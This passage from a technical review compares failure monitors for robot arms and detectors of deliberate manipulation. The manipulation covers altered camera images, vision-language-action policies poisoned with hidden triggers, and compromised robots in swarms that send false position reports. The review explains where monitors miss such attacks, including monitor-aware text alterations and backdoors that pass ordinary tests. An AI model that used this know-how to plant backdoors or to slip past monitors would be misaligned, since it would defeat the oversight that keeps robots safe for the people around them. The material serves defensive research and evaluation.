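The test used 178 rollouts of a real arm, of which 135 failed. Some rollouts had unrelated objects in the background or unusual starting positions.

| Task | TPR | FPR | Balanced accuracy | Best other monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
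| Placing an object in a bowl | 33% | 0% | 0.667 | 0.728 (RND) |
| Pouring a ball from a cup | 81% | 17% | 0.823 | 0.719 (ACE) |
| Setting a fallen cup upright | 60% | 17% | 0.714 | 0.651 (PCA-kmeans) |
| All rollouts | 59% | 12% | 0.734 | 0.652 (ACE) |

ACE, the action-chunk entropy score from FIPER, was RAFAIL's strongest competitor overall. RAFAIL caught 79 failures and raised 5 false alarms, while ACE caught 63 and raised 7. RAFAIL's balanced accuracy was 8 points higher. If the two monitors' errors were independent, the 95% interval for that difference would run from about −1 to 18 points, so RAFAIL's lead is plausible but uncertain.

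Without the importance test, the monitor caught 116 failures but flagged 30 of the 43 successes. Adding the test removed 25 of those 30 false alarms but also 37 of the correct alarms. On the pouring task, the monitor did slightly better without the test, because the pairs' novelty scores alone separated failures from successes well.

FIPER did badly here because of its AND rule. ACE alone caught 47% of the failures, and RND alone caught 38% or 56%, depending on how Schneider and colleagues summarised the policy's internal features. FIPER, which requires both alarms at once, caught only 4% or 10%. If the two scores had been independent, it should have caught about 18% or 26%. The scores may have flagged mostly different failures, or the same ones at different times.

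The comparison may also depend on how well the thresholds suited the policy. Schneider and colleagues set them using only 12 human demonstrations per task rather than the policy's own successful rollouts, and this can cause extra false alarms. One version of RND flagged every rollout of the fallen-cup task.

RAFAIL can also show an operator which pair of objects triggered the alarm. The pair it identified matched the team's own judgement in 93% of correct alarms in the placing task and in 68 to 69% in the other two tasks. Schneider and colleagues warn that RAFAIL may miss small position errors, forces that don't change the visible geometry, and problems with objects outside its list. Small position errors could explain why it caught only a third of the failures in the placing task, but they report no test of this.

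### Why the ranking changes between studies

STAC had an accuracy of 0.96 on box closing in Agia and colleagues' test. It did much worse when Römer and colleagues later compared it with their ensemble score, VFD, with an average balanced accuracy of at most 0.64. On the real arm, a version of VFD scored 0.68. STAC and ACE scored 14 and 25 points lower, not necessarily in that order, so STAC scored either 0.54 or 0.43, where guessing would score 0.50.

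Push-T allows a closer comparison, because three papers report tests of STAC on it. STAC's balanced accuracy was above 0.90 in Agia and colleagues' test. In two later papers led by Römer, it was 0.71 (the FIPER paper) and at most 0.55 (the VFD paper). The tests differed. Agia and colleagues trained a policy on 200 demonstrations and then changed the size and proportions of the block. For the VFD paper, Römer and colleagues left the block unchanged and monitored a policy that succeeded in only 20% of rollouts. Such a weak policy may replan erratically even when it succeeds, which would make its successes hard for STAC to tell from its failures.

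STAC's settings could also explain part of the difference. Agia and colleagues chose the number of action samples and the parameters of the distance measure for each task. STAC's TPR on Push-T depends heavily on how many actions the robot executes between predictions. A later group that uses STAC as a baseline may spend less time adjusting it than adjusting its own method.

FIPER's results vary as well. Its average balanced accuracy was 0.78 in its own paper, while a version of it scored 0.82 in the PATCH test and only 0.52 to 0.53 in the RAFAIL test. In all five of these papers, the team's own monitor had the highest average. This can happen without dishonesty, because a team develops its monitor for the failures it has in mind, usually tests it on tasks where those failures occur, and is more likely to publish if the monitor scores best.

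A benchmark run by a monitor's own developers can show that the monitor's score separates failures from successes in at least one setting. Its ablations can also show which parts of the monitor matter in that setting, since the policy and rollouts stay the same. It is weaker evidence that the monitor will outperform another one on a different robot. The weaknesses developers report in their own monitor are more credible than the leads they report over competitors, because they had no incentive to look for tests that reveal weaknesses. STAC's 44% TPR on consistent failures is one such weakness, and it also follows from how STAC's score works.

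A team choosing a monitor should therefore record failures of its own policy, sort them by type and measure the TPR for each type. It should also record successful runs in scenes with harmless changes and measure the FPR on them. With about 30 failures of each type, the 95% interval for a TPR of 80% would run from roughly 61% to 92%. A sample of that size can distinguish a monitor that catches most failures of one type from one that catches hardly any, but not two monitors whose TPRs differ by a few points.

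## Detecting deliberately manipulated behaviour

Most recorded failures of a robot policy are accidental, but an attacker can also cause them deliberately by altering the camera input, poisoning the training data, or taking over one robot in a group. Few studies have tested the monitors described so far against such manipulation. Most published rates for detecting it come from detectors built specifically for that task.

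### How deliberate failures differ from accidents

Accidental failures are often easy to notice. The University of Stuttgart's *Antagonistic Behavior in Networks of Systems* gives the example of a robot that stops moving because of a hardware fault. A manipulated robot may instead move smoothly and without hesitation towards the wrong goal. A policy pursuing a wrong plan can look similar, but in a manipulated robot somebody chose the plan and may have wanted it to look ordinary. *Anomalously acting agents* (2024) describes intentional antagonism in robot teams as harder to detect than error.

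Ordinary testing may not reveal that a policy has been manipulated. *TMT* (2026) studied three versions of OpenVLA-OFT that had been poisoned to behave normally until a particular signal appears. They completed 94 to 95% of ordinary rollouts, but at most 0.4% of rollouts with the signal. Conformal calibration on the ordinary successes would give no guarantee about the manipulated rollouts. A measured detection rate is also less reliable for manipulation than for accidental failures, because the next attacker can choose a different manipulation.

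The next table sets out when each signal could respond. The entries follow from how the scores work, and most of them are untested.

| Signal | When it could respond to manipulation |
| --- | --- |
| Ensemble disagreement | At least one copy has a separate origin and separate training data |
| Action consistency | The manipulation starts mid-rollout and changes the plan abruptly |
| Novelty of observations | The scene or the robot's path looks unlike familiar rollouts |
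| Value function or probe | It has the requested goal, or learned from similar manipulation |
| Video model | An unaltered camera shows the wrong object or place |
| Comparison between sensors | At least one of the sensors is still trustworthy |

Each signal needs a reference that the manipulation has not affected, and an ordinary ensemble may lack one. In *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, Wang, Xu and Li (2026) point out that altered images that mislead a public VLA are also likely to mislead versions fine-tuned from it. Ensemble members fine-tuned from the same model could therefore agree on the same wrong action.

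### An antagonist in a team of robots

*Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel, 2025) studied robots that spread out to watch an area. Every three seconds, each robot reports its position to the others and moves to cover the part of the area nearest to it. A compromised robot can try to take control of one place and keep the others away.

Their detector learned only from normal behaviour, in 350 simulated runs. A neural network estimates how probable each reported move is, given the shape of the area and the positions of the other robots. Three criteria turn these estimates into a verdict on a robot:

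1. The naive criterion flags the robot if a single move has a probability density below a threshold.
2. The binomial criterion counts the moves below the threshold and flags the robot if that count would be improbable for a normal robot.
3. The mean criterion averages the logarithm of the density over all moves and flags the robot if the average is too low.

Wenger and colleagues set the thresholds on 100 further normal runs, aiming for a false-positive rate of at most 5%. They then simulated 1,000 runs for each of five types of antagonist, with 3 to 20 robots and one antagonist per run. Sensitivity here is the true-positive rate for antagonistic robots, and specificity is the true-negative rate for normal ones.

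| Robot | Binomial criterion | Mean criterion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads straight for its target | Slightly more sensitive than the mean | Sensitivity at least 80% |
| Behaves normally at first, then drifts | Slightly more sensitive than the mean | Sensitivity at least 80% |
| Leans towards its target, mildly | Slightly more sensitive than the mean | Sensitivity at least 80% |
| Leans towards its target, strongly | Slightly more sensitive than the mean | Sensitivity 88% |
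| Reports false positions | Unsuitable | Sensitivity at least 80% |
| Normal | Specificity below 95% | Specificity above 95% |

Wenger and colleagues show most of these rates only in bar charts, so the table gives the limits and comparisons they state in words. The naive criterion was sensitive, but like other per-step thresholds it flagged too many normal robots. Antagonists that deviated more aggressively were easier to detect. For the strongly leaning type, sensitivity rises from 88% to 96% when antagonists that never reached their goal are excluded, so many of the misses were harmless.

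#### Why the binomial criterion misses a single false message

The robot that reports false positions imitates normal movement in its messages until it reaches its target, and then reports where it really is. The rest of the team therefore sees one abnormal move, a sudden jump. The binomial criterion flags a robot with $k$ abnormal moves out of $n$ if

$$\binom{n}{k} f^k (1-f)^{n-k} < 0.05$$

where $f$ is the share of a normal robot's moves that fall below the threshold. Suppose $f$ is 5% and the robot has made 15 moves. A normal robot has no abnormal moves with probability 46%, exactly one with probability 37%, two with 13% and three with 3%. The criterion therefore needs three abnormal moves before it flags anything. At this $f$, one abnormal move is never enough in a run of up to 50 moves, the limit in the simulations. The size of the jump makes no difference, because a slightly odd move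 and a physically impossible one both count as one.

Another weakness of the formula is that it uses the probability of exactly $k$ abnormal moves. With $f$ at 5%, it would flag a robot that made 59 moves with no abnormal ones. Using the probability of $k$ or more abnormal moves would avoid this.

The mean criterion takes the size of the jump into account. Suppose normal moves have a log density of 5, the threshold is 3 and the jump scores −40. If the jump is the 15th move, the average falls to (14 × 5 − 40) / 15 = 2, and the robot is flagged. If all later moves are normal, the average would be above the threshold again by the 50th move, at 4.1. In one of the simulated runs, a correctly flagged antagonist returned to normal status in this way, so a team should keep an alarm active until somebody has checked the robot.

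The physical tests consisted of 206 runs with three to five robots. Sensitivity was slightly lower than in simulation, and the mean criterion missed some false reports because the smaller area made the jumps smaller. The naive criterion was very sensitive to false reports. A team could supplement the mean criterion with a single-move test calibrated on the lowest density in each normal run.

#### The cost of excluding a robot

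Once the detector flags a robot, the others can ignore its messages and cover the area without it. In a team of 20 normal robots, a 5% false-positive rate would exclude an average of one robot per mission. A 1% limit would reduce this to one robot every five missions. Wenger and colleagues also tested the 1% limit and found a wider gap between simulated and physical results.

In a follow-up, *Data-Based Detection of Antagonistic Agents in a Robot Swarm*, Wenger, Eberhard and Ebel (2026) had the robots guard a moving herd of animals against poachers. They report that adding more antagonists did not affect the detector's performance.

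### Altered camera input

Wang and colleagues detect altered images by comparing two estimates of where the robot is. The joint sensors, the known shape of the arm and the calibrated camera show where the arm should appear in the image. The VLA's own visual features show which patches of the image the policy represents as robot. The score is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\, d_k^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of the "robot" evidence in patch $k$, and $d_k$ is the distance from that patch to the nearest one where the arm should be. If 90% of the evidence lies on the arm and 10% lies ten patches away, the score is $\sqrt{0.1 \times 100}$, or about 3.2 patches. The method needs no examples of altered images, but it does need joint readings that nobody has tampered with.

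For each kind of alteration, Wang and colleagues compared 280 normal and 280 altered images in each of four sets of simulated tasks. The sensor comparison's average AUROC ranged from 0.974 to 0.999 for OpenVLA and from 0.950 to 0.998 for π0. A novelty score based on the nearest familiar features did equally well on some alterations, but on the most natural-looking one it reached only 0.781 for OpenVLA and 0.713 for π0, while the sensor comparison reached 0.974 and 0.950.

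These figures are for single images, so they don't show how many normal rollouts would contain a false alarm. Indirect evidence suggests that false alarms did little harm. After an alarm, the system masks the suspicious patches and lets the robot continue, and this changed the success rate on unaltered input by at most 3 percentage points. On a real arm, the system detected the alteration in all 20 trials (95% interval 83 to 100%). The robot completed 16 of those trials, compared with 5 of 20 without the defence and 19 of 20 with unaltered input.

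The comparison covers only alterations that disturb how the policy represents the robot. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an alteration could instead affect how the policy perceives objects. In their tests, alterations designed to keep the score low also did less damage, but those tests covered one kind of alteration on one set of tasks.

Comparing two outputs of the same policy gives weaker protection. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tested a monitor that checks whether a VLA's actions match its written plan. At an FPR of 5%, the monitor caught every case in which swapped object names made the plan name the wrong object. With altered images, it caught only 8.5 to 38% at an FPR of 10%, where random alarms would catch 10%, probably because the plan and the actions both depend on the altered image and so still agree. When attackers changed the text with the monitor in mind, it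 caught at most 7% at the same FPR.

### Policies trained on poisoned data

In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) look for signs of poisoning in the policy's activations. They calculate a measure of uncertainty for each part of the image at each layer. This measure normally varies across the image but became nearly uniform when the poisoned behaviour was active. They set the threshold using only normal rollouts. In simulation, the monitor detected 1,989 of 2,000 manipulated rollouts for one kind of poisoning and all 2,000 for another, with no false alarms in 2,000 normal rollouts for either.

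*TMT* tested this monitor again, along with several failure monitors and its own new detector. The three poisoned policies either disrupted the task, redirected the robot to another object or opened the gripper at the wrong time. Each cell below gives the percentage of manipulated rollouts detected, followed by the percentage of normal rollouts flagged. "Familiar" means the monitor learned from normal rollouts of all the tasks. "New" means it learned from three tasks and was tested on others.

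| Monitor | Disrupted, familiar | Disrupted, new | Redirected, familiar | Redirected, new | Gripper, familiar | Gripper, new |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RND on the robot's state | 99 / 3 | 1 / 9 | 86 / 3 | 1 / 37 | 60 / 4 | 17 / 30 |
| logpZO | 100 / 9 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 12 | 0 / 41 | 94 / 20 | 10 / 40 |
| FIPER, novelty part only | 30 / 5 | 0 / 2 | 70 / 4 | 5 / 1 | 100 / 7 | 26 / 0 |
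| TrustVLA | 100 / 0 | 100 / 1 | 19 / 22 | 18 / 51 | 10 / 22 | 0 / 0 |
| *TMT* | 100 / 2 | 100 / 1 | 95 / 1 | 83 / 9 | 100 / 1 | 74 / 0 |

On familiar tasks, the failure monitors could detect much of the manipulation, although logpZO also raised many false alarms. On new tasks, they mostly failed. RND flagged 37% of the normal rollouts and under 1% of the redirected ones, so an alarm was evidence that the robot had *not* been redirected. A novelty score can be higher for an unfamiliar task than for a robot smoothly carrying the wrong object. *TMT* suggests that such monitors struggle to distinguish redirected rollouts from normal ones because the redirected behaviour is coherent and goal-directed.

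The results for TrustVLA agree with those of Fu and colleagues on the disrupted policy, a kind of poisoning that both studies used, but are far worse on the other two kinds. A near-perfect detection rate for one kind of poisoning is therefore weak evidence of the rate for another.

The new detector did better than the failure monitors on new tasks, but it had already encountered the manipulation once, an advantage they did not have. It combines a score for how novel the policy's input is with a score for how unusually the activations change from one layer to the next. The system chooses which pair of layers to watch after it has flagged a manipulated rollout on a familiar task. On new tasks, the layer score, which depends on that choice, caught 83% of the redirected rollouts by itself, while the novelty score alone caught 0.6%.

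*TMT* counts any rollout without the signal as normal, even if the robot fails by accident, so a correct alarm about a dropped object would count as a false alarm. The poisoned policies failed in 5 to 6% of ordinary rollouts, which could explain some of the lower false-alarm rates, but not a rate of 37%.

The detectors' rankings also changed with the policy and the robot. On new tasks, FIPER's novelty part detected 5% of redirected rollouts with OpenVLA-OFT but 87% with π0.5, where it also flagged 8% of normal rollouts. On a physical arm running π0.5, RND and the new detector both detected every redirected rollout without a false alarm. FIPER's novelty part also detected them all but flagged 27% of normal rollouts, while logpZO detected 67% and flagged no normal rollouts. None of these tests included ensembles, STAC, value functions, SAFE or vision-language models, so the detection rates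 of those methods for poisoned policies remain unknown.

After an alarm, TrustVLA searches for a small image area that restores a normal score when masked, and paints over it. If it finds none, it stops relying on the policy's recovery and reports the problem. On two physical tasks, the poisoned policy succeeded in 17 and 28 of 30 attempts without the signal, but in only 1 of 30 on each task with it. Painting over the signal raised this to 15 and 24 of 30. *TMT* instead retrained the poisoned policies to act the same way with and without the signal, which restored success rates in simulation to 92–96%. This retraining needs observations that contain the signal, so a team has to identify the manipulation before removing it.
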